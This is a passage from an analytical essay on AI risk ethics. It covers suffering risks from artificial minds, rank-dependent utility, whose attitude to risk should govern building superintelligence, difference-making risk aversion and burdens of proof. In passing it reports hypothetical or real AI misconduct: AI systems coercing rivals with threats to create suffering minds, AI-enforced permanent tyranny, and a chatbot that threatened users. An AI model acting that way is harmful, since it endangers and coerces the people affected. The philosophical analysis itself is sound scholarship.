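The largest possible harms involve artificial minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, about a million billion times today's human population. If even a small fraction of these minds suffered badly, the total would exceed all the suffering in history. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions because that is efficient.

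A future worse than extinction could come about without anyone wanting it. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so a superintelligence might give its worker systems something like pain if that were the easiest way to control them. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or fighting, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, through which people build skills and friendships. A superintelligence that needed only obedient workers might therefore leave out pleasure. It might also run detailed simulations of people to study them, then delete them.

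Human control might not prevent any of this. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI built to care only about humans could be indifferent to every other mind. People might also create suffering minds for their own amusement, as game characters to hurt. So part of the 5 per cent chance of misery comes from futures that most people would describe as having safe AI.

All this depends on whether artificial minds can suffer, which nobody knows. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks AI suffering as the most significant of the four main risks it examines, because of how many minds might suffer and how severely. It also considers the risk low if AI systems are not conscious. Uncertainty about whether AI can suffer lowers the chance of such suffering but probably doesn't make it negligible. Forgoing advanced AI wouldn't remove the risk completely, because less capable AI systems might also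 be able to suffer, just as mice can without matching human experts at anything.

Some measures that make AI safer for people could harm digital minds, if those minds have interests. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists monitoring, shutdown, altering memories and shaping preferences as examples. If safety concerns shape the first laws and institutions, later generations may find it hard to change rules that ignore the welfare of these minds. The report compares this with the long delay in recognising animal suffering. A government that builds AI as carefully as possible could therefore lower the risk of extinction while entrenching cruel treatment of digital minds.

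Lock-in is a danger for people as well. An AI-run police force can work without anyone who might refuse an order, and an AI ruler need not die. That removes the two ordinary limits on how long a tyranny lasts, which is the main reason to think advanced AI makes permanent oppression more likely.

Conflict between AI systems is the other distinctive danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large project from suffering that a powerful agent inflicts on purpose. An AI might try to win concessions from a rival by threatening to create suffering minds, if the rival or the people it served cared about such minds. It might then carry out some threats to keep others credible. This danger probably grows with the number of powerful systems, so a poorly enforced pause that let more groups reach the frontier could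 make it worse, while an effective ban would avoid it.

### Could superintelligence be the cure?

Sotala and Gloor's title mentions a cure because a superintelligence with the right values could prevent nearly any kind of lasting misery. They worry that if anxious, overworked minds turned out to be the most productive, employers who treated them well might lose out to competitors who didn't, even though almost everyone disliked the result. A single superintelligence in charge of the world could stop that competition, but a permanent tyranny would also need a single power that nobody can resist.

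Their examples are a weaker case for building than they seem. Most of the harms they say a superintelligence could prevent, such as overworked copies of human brains and games full of sentient victims, require very advanced computing. These harms are good reasons to want a well-meaning superintelligence in a world that already has such technology, but a world that had forgone advanced AI and the research that leads to it might never face them.

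Some also argue that misery is unlikely on either path. Many people want the future to go well, and almost nobody wants it to go badly for its own sake. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to colonise space could probably make its inhabitants' lives worth living, and Carl Shulman has argued that even a weak preference for creating happiness over suffering could make total happiness exceed total suffering. Sotala and Gloor answer that good intentions did not prevent factory farms or the slave trade, and that many things have to go right for a life to go well, while one thing going wrong can ruin it. Their historical examples show that new technology can cause vast suffering as a by-product, but are weaker evidence that the suffering would be permanent, since people abolished the slave trade.

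In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) objects to treating human control as the good outcome and loss of control as the bad one. He cites Brian Tomasik, who researches how to reduce suffering and gives only a 52 per cent chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding thinks horrific outcomes with and without human control deserve roughly equal attention, and finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall. But Tomasik's figure compares two futures that both contain advanced AI, so while it is a reason to doubt that keeping control would prevent misery, it is not evidence about whether forgoing AI would.

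On balance, vast and lasting misery seems more likely if people build advanced AI. It requires either enormous numbers of minds or a regime that can't fall, and advanced AI makes both much easier to create. The top row of the table, where misery is more likely after building, is therefore easier to defend than the bottom one. Fear of such futures is then a reason against building, but whether it is decisive depends on a five-to-one ratio that nobody can measure. With those numbers, someone at *k* = 2 should still build.

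Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's advice to work directly on reducing misery applies whether or not AI development continues. Vinding would rather people work on preventing the worst AI outcomes than campaign for a pause. Developers could avoid training systems to feel anything like pain, and legislators could give artificial minds some protection before anyone profits from mistreating them. Governments that chose to forgo AI could write limits on surveillance into the treaty enforcing the ban.

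## Whose attitude to risk should govern a choice made for everyone?

REU yields a verdict on AI only once someone supplies a value of *k*. In the first payoff table, a 55 per cent chance of safety is enough to justify building at *k* = 1 but not at *k* = 2. Buchak thinks both attitudes can be reasonable, because people may differ over how much they would give up for safety. A birdwatcher choosing a nature reserve for herself can follow her own attitude to risk, but a decision to build superintelligence also affects people who would reject the odds.

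*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, distinguishes three views about which attitude to risk someone should use when choosing for others. The chooser might be free to use any attitude that rationality permits, might have to use a single attitude required of everyone in such cases, or might have to defer to the people affected.

### A cautious default

In Buchak's view, when you choose for another person, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume that they have "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". She calls this the Risk Principle. If you follow it, nobody can complain that you exposed them to a gamble they might reasonably have refused.

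She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could care about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. That corresponds to a *k* of about 2.6, and maximin is well beyond this limit. With that *k*, the Risk Principle would allow building in the first table if the chance of safety were above about 0.70, compared with 0.40 under expected utility. For anyone whose estimate is outside the range from 0.40 to 0.70, every *k* from 1 to 2.6 gives the same verdict. Many people who argue about AI have estimates well outside that range, so agreeing on an attitude to risk would leave much of their dispute unresolved.

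Buchak illustrates the case for making caution the default with a carpool driver who finds that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to take the risk. She admits that she doesn't know why a complaint about too much risk should count for more than a complaint about too little. In a talk in July, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for other people is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among them. That connection may help explain the difference, since many people already accept that a loss to someone badly off matters more than an equal gain to someone well off.

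Buchak developed the principle for climate policy. In her example, unrestricted industry carries a 5 per cent chance of severe warming, and limits on emissions cut this to 1 per cent. Severe warming would be worth −10,000 to future people and −1,000 to present people. If it doesn't happen, unrestricted industry is worth 500 to each group and limits are worth 0. On these numbers, present people should favour the limits only if their *k* is above about 9.8, but future people should favour them if theirs is above about 1.2. Nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk, so under the principle we assume they are very cautious. They are also at least as numerous as present people and have more to lose, so Buchak concludes that policy should be very cautious.

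This argument fits AI less well. If AI kills everyone, the victims are people alive now, and the future people whose caution is supposed to guide the decision never exist. The argument fits disasters that leave survivors better, such as a lasting tyranny. Buchak also leaves open what to do when a policy might bring wonderful results to bold people now and terrible results to people later, a case that may be closer to the choice about AI.

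### Should the most cautious person decide?

Pettigrew describes eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader has to decide whether to start a dangerous section where, if she falls, everyone falls. She can't consult the others, but she knows them well. They all agree on the odds, how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but five would go on and three would turn back because their attitudes to risk differ. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, despite the majority's preference.

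Pettigrew doesn't think the most cautious person should always prevail. He finds the Risk Principle too strong because it tells you to refuse a gamble for an acquaintance even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that they would object. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would reject the danger. He limits the principle to choices that could harm someone. If your travelling companion would prefer Budapest, which is sure to be very good, you do no wrong by choosing Bucharest, which might be merely good or might be wonderful.

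His amended principle averages the risk functions of everyone affected and gives extra weight to the cautious ones, though he doesn't say how much. Suppose humanity is divided like the hikers, with five-eighths of people at *k* = 1 and three-eighths at *k* = 3. The next table applies several ways of combining their attitudes to the first payoff table.

| How to combine the attitudes | Build if the chance of safety exceeds |
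|---|---|
| The majority decides | 0.40 |
| Everyone's attitude has equal weight | 0.54 |
| Each cautious person counts double | 0.61 |
| Everyone must agree to build | 0.74 |

If cautious people get extra weight but no veto, the threshold falls somewhere between 0.54 and 0.74, and the hikers case does not help narrow that range.

People seem to choose roughly as Pettigrew recommends. *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a review by Pavel Atanasov of 18 studies with 4,784 participants, who were slightly more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. The difference appeared only when losses were possible, which fits Pettigrew's restriction to harm. But this is only evidence of how people choose, and they may be cautious for others mainly because they fear blame.

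### Does a person's caution tell us what is good for them?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. If an attitude to risk is only a person's judgment about how to pursue their own goals, someone else who wants to serve that person's interests has little reason to adopt it. They make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, which is important for AI because it covers a legislature voting on a ban but not a chief executive deciding whether to train a new model.

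If attitudes to risk do reflect people's interests, a different problem arises. In one example, two policies affect only Ann and Bob, giving them a small benefit, a large one or nothing.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann | Small | Small | Small |
| First policy, Bob | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy, Ann | Large | Nothing | Small |
| Second policy, Bob | Small | Small | Nothing |

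Suppose the small benefit is worth 1, the large one is worth 10, and both people have *k* = 2. Ann likes certainty, so the first policy is worth 1 to her and the second about 0.98. Bob will probably get nothing either way, so he prefers a chance at the large benefit, and the first policy is worth 0.001 to him and the second 0.0004. Both are better off with the first policy by their own standards.

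Yet in every column the two policies provide the same pair of benefits and differ only in who gets which. A government that favours neither person should be indifferent between the policies, and could hardly ask a third person to pay for the first one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's interests, at least if REU is the right account of rational preference. They accept that someone could reasonably reject their idea of impartiality instead of accepting this conclusion.

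They also object to giving cautious attitudes extra weight. They suggest it might be fairer to give all reasonable attitudes equal weight, or to rank one option above another only if it ranks higher under every reasonable attitude. If reasonable attitudes run from *k* = 1 to 2.6, the second method ranks building higher above 0.70 and forgoing higher below 0.40, and gives no answer in between.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler explanation of the hikers case is that the leader has a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. And it explains why you may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since nobody gets hurt. They claim only that such a duty fits these intuitions better, not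 that it exists.

It does fit them better, but attitudes may still matter. If the leader knew that all seven others would want to go on, most people would probably let her continue without asking them. Their attitudes would then be evidence that they would consent, and Buchak allows that consent or hypothetical consent might be the right way to specify her principle more fully.

### What if the decision changes people's attitudes?

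Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so change which people will exist. Philosophers call the resulting puzzles the non-identity problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a policy can change how cautious those people are.

To adapt their example to AI, suppose AI has a 55 per cent chance of being safe, people born into a world that built it would grow up cautious (*k* = 2), and people born into a world without it would grow up bold (*k* = 1). If humanity builds AI, the resulting cautious people would say it should have forgone AI, since they value the gamble at about 30 and forgoing at 40. If humanity forgoes AI, the resulting bold people would say it should have built it, since they value the gamble at 55. A government that defers to the people its choice creates will therefore choose wrongly by their standards, whichever option it picks.

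A common solution to similar puzzles is to judge each option only by the attitudes of those who would exist if it were chosen. This removes the contradiction, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that it can recommend a plainly worse option. Suppose two ways of building AI each have a 55 per cent chance of being safe. The first would produce cautious people and is worth 100 if it succeeds, while the second would produce bold people and is worth 95 if it succeeds. Judged by their own people's attitudes, the first is worth 30 and the second 52. Under this rule, the government should choose the second, giving people worse lives at the same odds because they would mind the risk less.

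Pettigrew's partial answer is that we should reject a gamble if every population that might exist would reject it, since we then don't need to know which one will exist. He thinks this condition may often hold, because most people studied so far have been risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it is unlikely to hold, and point out that the puzzles arise again even if every population is cautious, as long as some are more cautious than others.

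### Adding up people or adding up outcomes

Even if everyone has the same attitude to risk, there are two ways to apply it to a group. A government could add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply the risk function to the totals, or it could work out how good the gamble is for each person, given their attitude, and then add up the results. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that this choice undermines the case for extreme caution about future generations.

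Under expected utility, the order of aggregation makes no difference if the population is fixed and everyone uses the same probabilities. It also makes no difference under REU if everyone has the same attitude to risk and shares the same fate, as when AI either saves everybody or kills everybody. But suppose AI is certain to leave half of humanity at 100 and the other half at 0, nobody knows which half they will be in, and forgoing AI would leave everyone at 40.

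| Order | Build | Forgo | Verdict at *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes added up first | 50 on average, for certain | 40 | Build |
| Each person's prospects first | 25 for each person | 40 | Forgo |

Mogensen uses a case with the same structure as Ann and Bob's to argue that respecting people's attitudes requires starting with each person's prospects. If everyone affected would refuse a gamble for themselves, it is hard to see how taking it could respect their attitudes. But starting with each person's prospects conflicts with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes matters. In Ann and Bob's case, both policies have equally good outcomes in every column, so a consequentialist has no reason to prefer the first policy.

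Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we need to justify our choice of risk function to people, rather than the final decision. Consequentialism tells us what to value but not how much risk to take in pursuing it, so we can use people's attitudes to risk to settle that. If they object that they would all have chosen differently, we can answer that they were each considering their own welfare while we were considering the total. Mogensen is unpersuaded because, in his example, total welfare is the same under both options. Any risk function would therefore allow the disputed choice, so defending it by citing people's own risk function shows no particular sensitivity to what they think. Mogensen's argument seems stronger, because people who care how much risk they bear are unlikely to be satisfied just because their attitudes were used to choose the risk function.

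For future people, neither order works. Starting with each person's prospects requires a level of welfare for that person in every outcome, and someone who is never born has none. Mogensen considers three ways round this:

- Count only people who are certain to exist. This is coherent, but it makes attitudes to risk nearly irrelevant to the long-run future.
- Give people who never exist a welfare of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible, since a non-existent person no more has a level of welfare than a height.
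- Work out people's prospects separately for each population that might exist, then combine the results. In one of his examples, this method lowers a gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56 merely because one outcome gains an extra person with a life worth living.

Adding up outcomes first avoids these problems, but it gives up the kind of respect that was supposed to justify the caution. Pettigrew's extinction result depends on adding up outcomes first, so at most it binds people who are cautious themselves or who accept his reply. On this argument, only the attitudes of the eight billion people now alive could matter for AI.

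### Whose attitude governs AI now?

At present, a few executives' attitudes to risk count most. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares them to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the executives, the driver asks the passengers first. If several companies can build advanced AI and each follows its own judgment, the one most willing to take risks decides for everybody, which is close to the reverse of the Risk Principle.

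*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that the people most vulnerable to a technology are often not the ones responsible for making it safe. The same is true of aviation and medicines, but those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement, legal liability and a public that expects very low risk. The survey describes comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

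One could ask people how much risk they would accept. Häggström discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest acceptable chance of extinction from AI a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 per cent. If companies applied that limit to each new model separately, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases.

The answers would also be hard to interpret. With the values in the first table, someone who refused any risk above 2 per cent would need a *k* of about 45. A person with no aversion to risk would give the same answer if they thought a world without advanced AI was worth 98 instead of 40. So someone may give a low number because they are cautious, or only because they are fairly content with the world as it is.

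Age and illness can matter more than attitude to risk. On Bostrom's figures with 3 per cent discounting, the highest acceptable risk is about 87 per cent for a risk-neutral person with five years left to live and 34 per cent for one with 60. The person with five years left would need a *k* of about 5 to be as reluctant as the other. Giving both Buchak's cautious default lowers the limits to about 55 and 15 per cent, so they would still disagree about a risk of 30 per cent.

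### If neither course has everyone's consent

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent. Building would then give each of these two people about 16 discounted years on average, while forgoing would give the older one about 4 and the younger one about 21. The older one would take the gamble of building and the younger one would refuse it, so either choice goes against the wishes of one of them. Building is better if we add up their expected years (33 against 26), and forgoing is better if we add up their prospects at *k* = 2 (26 against 16), but neither total gives either person a reason to consent.

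A right of veto can't settle the matter, since somebody would veto each course. Häggström reports a related problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which is that informed consent in medicine lets each patient opt out, but hardly any large engineering projects would go ahead if everyone could veto them. Häggström still thinks companies need democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That seems right, though an American election would consult only about one in 25 of the people at risk.

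The duty that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe concerns harm, so it arguably counts more heavily against building AI than against forgoing it. A company whose AI kills people has harmed them, while a government that forgoes AI only fails to save people from old age. This argument is good when a government simply declines to fund AI. It is weaker when the government uses force to stop others from developing a cure that patients want, and if a ban needed intrusive surveillance, that would also be a harm.

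The consent objection is strongest as an argument about who should decide. It gives companies a reason to accept limits set by bodies that answer to the public, though those bodies could still vote to build. It also favours ways of helping the sick that don't endanger anyone else. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) argues that taking a bold risk for someone is easier to justify when they have only bad options left. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, which deals with AI in therapy, Zhou (2026) holds that decision-makers should defer to patients' attitudes to risk when they know them. Both points support letting a dying patient try an experimental drug that would kill only that patient if it failed. They give much less support to launching a superintelligence on the patient's behalf, because the patient can't consent for the other people it would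 endanger.

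## Does it matter which course is treated as the default?

Someone can be cautious about how the world turns out, or about whether their own action will prove useless or harmful. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call the second attitude difference-making risk aversion. A person with this attitude picks a default, usually doing nothing, and subtracts its result from each option's result in every state. They are then risk-averse about the differences. (Minimax regret also uses differences, but measures them from the best option in each state, not from one fixed course.)

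The two kinds of caution can conflict, as fire insurance shows. Suppose a house is worth 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of burning down. Under REU with *k* = 2, someone who worries about ending up without a house would pay up to 19 for full cover. Someone who instead treats not buying as the default, and worries about the difference the purchase makes, would pay at most 1, because for them insurance is a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of wasting the premium.

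### Equal prospects, unequal treatment

St Jules gives a simpler example in *Better difference-making views*, with two equally likely states of the world. Through a chain of accidents, a tornado strikes in one state only if you act and in the other only if you don't.

| | State *a* | State *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 (tornado) | 1 (no tornado) |
| Act | 1 (no tornado) | 0 (tornado) |

Both options have an even chance of a tornado, so their prospects are identical. But acting either gains 1 or loses 1 compared with the default, and a person who is risk-averse about differences turns down that gamble. If the labels were swapped, they would turn down the other option. At *k* = 2, they stay with the default unless the act's good result is worth more than 3.

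This conflicts with the principle of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. An act that yields 2 or 0 dominates a default that yields 1 or 0, but the cautious person still keeps the default. Greaves and colleagues argue that anyone who simply wants the world to be better should prefer the dominating option, because it doesn't matter which state the good result falls in. Ordinary REU, applied to the outcomes themselves, always respects this principle.

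The attitude can also defeat a group's purposes. In another of their examples, two donors can each save two lives for certain, with a small harmful side effect, or back a risky project that will save either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. Both donors choose the safe option, so together they save four lives and cause two side effects. If both had backed the risky projects, they would have saved four lives with no side effects. Two foundations funding rival approaches to AI safety could make the same mistake.

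### How existential risk work ranks

Laura Duffy compared these attitudes in a Rethink Priorities study, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* It covers malaria nets, road safety laws, campaigns for cage-free hens, two ways of helping farmed shrimp, and projects to prevent catastrophes, including existential ones. The catastrophe projects have two versions, a conservative one and a risky one with a higher expected value and a greater chance of doing harm. Duffy assumed that their benefits last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

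Duffy models aversion to the worst states of the world with REU, and aversion to making no difference in three ways. The first gives extra weight to the lowest-ranked differences, and the second weights bad differences by their size. Under both, a project to prevent catastrophe succeeds only if it averts one that would otherwise have happened. The third also counts lowering the chance of a catastrophe as a benefit, using a cautious estimate of the reduction. Duffy treats aversion to unknown probabilities as a separate attitude, which is also part of the third model and can be added to REU.

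The scores below are powers of ten per $1,000 spent, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit. Negative scores mean the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | REU | Extra weight by rank | Extra weight by size | Chance reduced, strong caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
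| Risky, shorter | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative, shorter | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky, long-lasting project ranks first under expected value and REU, and last in all three difference-making columns. Under the rank-weighted model, modest caution is enough to rule out funding any of the four catastrophe projects. For example, it rules them out for someone who would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,000, where the threshold under expected value is 1 per cent. With the risk function used here, a 3 per cent threshold corresponds to a *k* of about 1.3.

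Many of the inputs are guesses, as Duffy says. The REU column also leaves out futures worse than extinction, which explains why it supports preventing extinction while Pettigrew's calculation with the same rule did not. The study concerns small donations, which have a tiny chance of averting anything. A government deciding about AI could have a large effect, so the rankings don't directly apply to its decision.

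### Is it reasonable to care about one's own difference?

Defenders of this kind of caution point out that people usually know more about what their action will change than about how good the whole world will be. They also note that most people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who happens to get home safely, which suggests that actual results matter morally. Improvement may also have value of its own, since a life that starts badly and gets better seems preferable to one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same total happiness.

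The attitude isn't necessarily vain, either. Someone might object when a stranger spends millions on a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing, even though the objector's own record is not at stake. But the appeal to knowledge has a serious weakness, because people often know something about the background and this attitude makes them ignore it. For example, the owner of the uninsured house knows that it might burn down.

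Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explains that caring about the difference your money makes amounts to assuming that the status quo carries no risk. If the status quo might turn out badly, a charity that improves the bad outcomes works as insurance, so a risk-averse person has extra reason to support it. Continued frontier development, taken as the status quo, is very risky.

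Uncertainty about the rest of the world can also weaken the case for ordinary caution. *Exceeding Expectations* considers a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Taken alone, the gamble doesn't dominate doing nothing, but it can once the value of everything else in the world is uncertain enough. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) proves this for any gamble with limited stakes and a positive average. This is a good reason for a small donor to be less cautious, but it has little force for a decision about advanced AI, because that decision would itself determine most of how the world turns out.

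### Building and pausing against two defaults

In the first payoff table, building is worth 100 or 0 and forgoing is worth 40. If a world without advanced AI is the default, building gains 60 if AI is safe and loses 40 if it is deadly. If continued development is the default, forgoing loses 60 if AI is safe and gains 40 if it is deadly. At *k* = 2, that difference is worth

−60 + (1 − *p*)² × 100,

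which is positive only when the chance of safety, *p*, is below about 0.23.

| Default | Expected utility builds if *p* exceeds | Difference-making REU (*k* = 2) builds if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A world without advanced AI | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Continued development | 0.40 | 0.23 |

At probabilities between 0.23 and 0.63, the cautious person keeps whichever course is the default. The top row, where forgoing is the default, matches ordinary REU because forgoing is worth 40 in both states. Maximin applied to differences would keep either default at any probability, because each alternative is worse than the default in one state.

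The same thing happens with a pause. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a pause would save a world that would otherwise be lost, and a 10 per cent chance that it would backfire and destroy a world that would otherwise have survived, perhaps by letting a reckless rival take the lead. In all other cases it changes nothing. The pause therefore raises the chance of survival by 15 percentage points. If survival is worth 100 and continued development is the default, its difference at *k* = 2 is worth

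−100 + 0.90² × 100 + 0.25² × 100 = −12.75,

so the rule rejects it. The chance of backfiring would have to fall to about 3 per cent before the rule accepted the pause. But if the pause were the default, continuing would be the risky intervention, worth about −43, and the rule would reject that even more firmly.

Possible backfires are easy to find. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes bad regulation, conflict between great powers, political polarisation and concentrated power. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on such risks, doubts that anyone can weigh them precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad on average without being arbitrary. St Jules warns that if every possible backfire counts, difference-making risk aversion could rule out almost any action. That includes building superintelligence, if not building it is the default.

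If the default is defined as doing nothing, it depends on who is deciding. A laboratory that does nothing builds no AI, while a legislature that does nothing lets the laboratory build. Suppose only one laboratory could build advanced AI, and everyone put the chance that it would be safe at 50 per cent. At *k* = 2, the laboratory should not build, and the legislature should not stop it from building.

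St Jules suggests several repairs. One is to measure the difference from each side and compare the results. With *k* = 2, this gives a threshold of 0.40 whichever course is the default. Expected utility gives the same threshold, so in this case the repair removes the caution along with the bias. Another is to measure each option against the best or worst available outcome, but then adding an option can change the verdict, as it can with minimax regret.

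### Who has to prove what?

A burden of proof also sets a default, because one course is followed unless someone produces enough evidence for the other. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued a statement on superintelligence (covered in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on development until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

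Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, objected to waiting until superintelligence is proven safe. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball could not see how existing research could continue under that condition, and feared that enforcing it worldwide would need an organisation with essentially unchecked power. Ball added that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which is a much more workable condition.

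Others put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote members of Congress who opposed a Californian safety bill on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) sets a similar default in law by requiring government restrictions on the lawful private use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. As a state law, it could not stop a federal ban.

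Casper and colleagues reply that a record without disasters can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on the tenth. They also point out that companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues would start with rules that uncover evidence, and these make sense under either default.

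Developers' control of the evidence is also the best argument for putting the burden of proof on them. Druzin and colleagues say developers should understand the dangers of their products before selling them, though they accept that this reading of the precautionary principle does not have enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not by itself reverse the burden of proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers present a "safety case", a structured argument that their system is safe, to governments with the expertise to check it. But *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proves that regulators can shift the burden onto companies in this way only for certain kinds of rules.

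Once we know who must supply the evidence, we still have to decide how much is enough. With the numbers in the first table, building maximises expected utility when the chance of safety is above 40 per cent. Requiring 95 per cent confidence that AI is safe before building it would be right only if a world without advanced AI were worth 95 instead of 40, or if people had a *k* of about 18. Requiring 95 per cent confidence that AI is deadly before banning it would also be right only if that world were worth 5. A strict standard in either direction therefore depends on a strong claim about values or caution, which its supporters should have to defend.

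### What could make one course the default?

The duty not to harm people gives developers some reason to treat not building as their default, but it gives legislatures little reason to treat permission as theirs. Granting permission is also an act, and a regulator who approved a deadly drug would be partly responsible for the deaths.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans, only 5 per cent supported the present course of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since someone can want both regulation and rapid progress. The poll is still decent evidence that continued development can't be justified by public consent. A permanent ban would need consent too, but most respondents favoured waiting for scientific agreement on safety, which is different from banning development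 permanently.

A pause that governments can end is easier to justify as the default than either building frontier AI or forgoing it, because it is reversible. This justification weakens the longer the pause lasts.

On present trends, frontier AI development will probably continue if nobody intervenes. That makes continued development the right baseline for predicting what a pause would change, but it doesn't show that continuing deserves the benefit of the doubt. A default set by present trends would also change with them. If governments signed a treaty to pause, for example, restraint would become the default.

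People can account for all of these considerations without choosing a default. They can include trends in their probabilities, and harm and consent in the values they give to outcomes. For example, someone who thinks it is worse for humanity to die in a gamble it never agreed to could score that outcome at −20 instead of 0. Expected utility would then favour building only if the chance of safety were above 50 per cent, instead of 40, whichever course was treated as the default.
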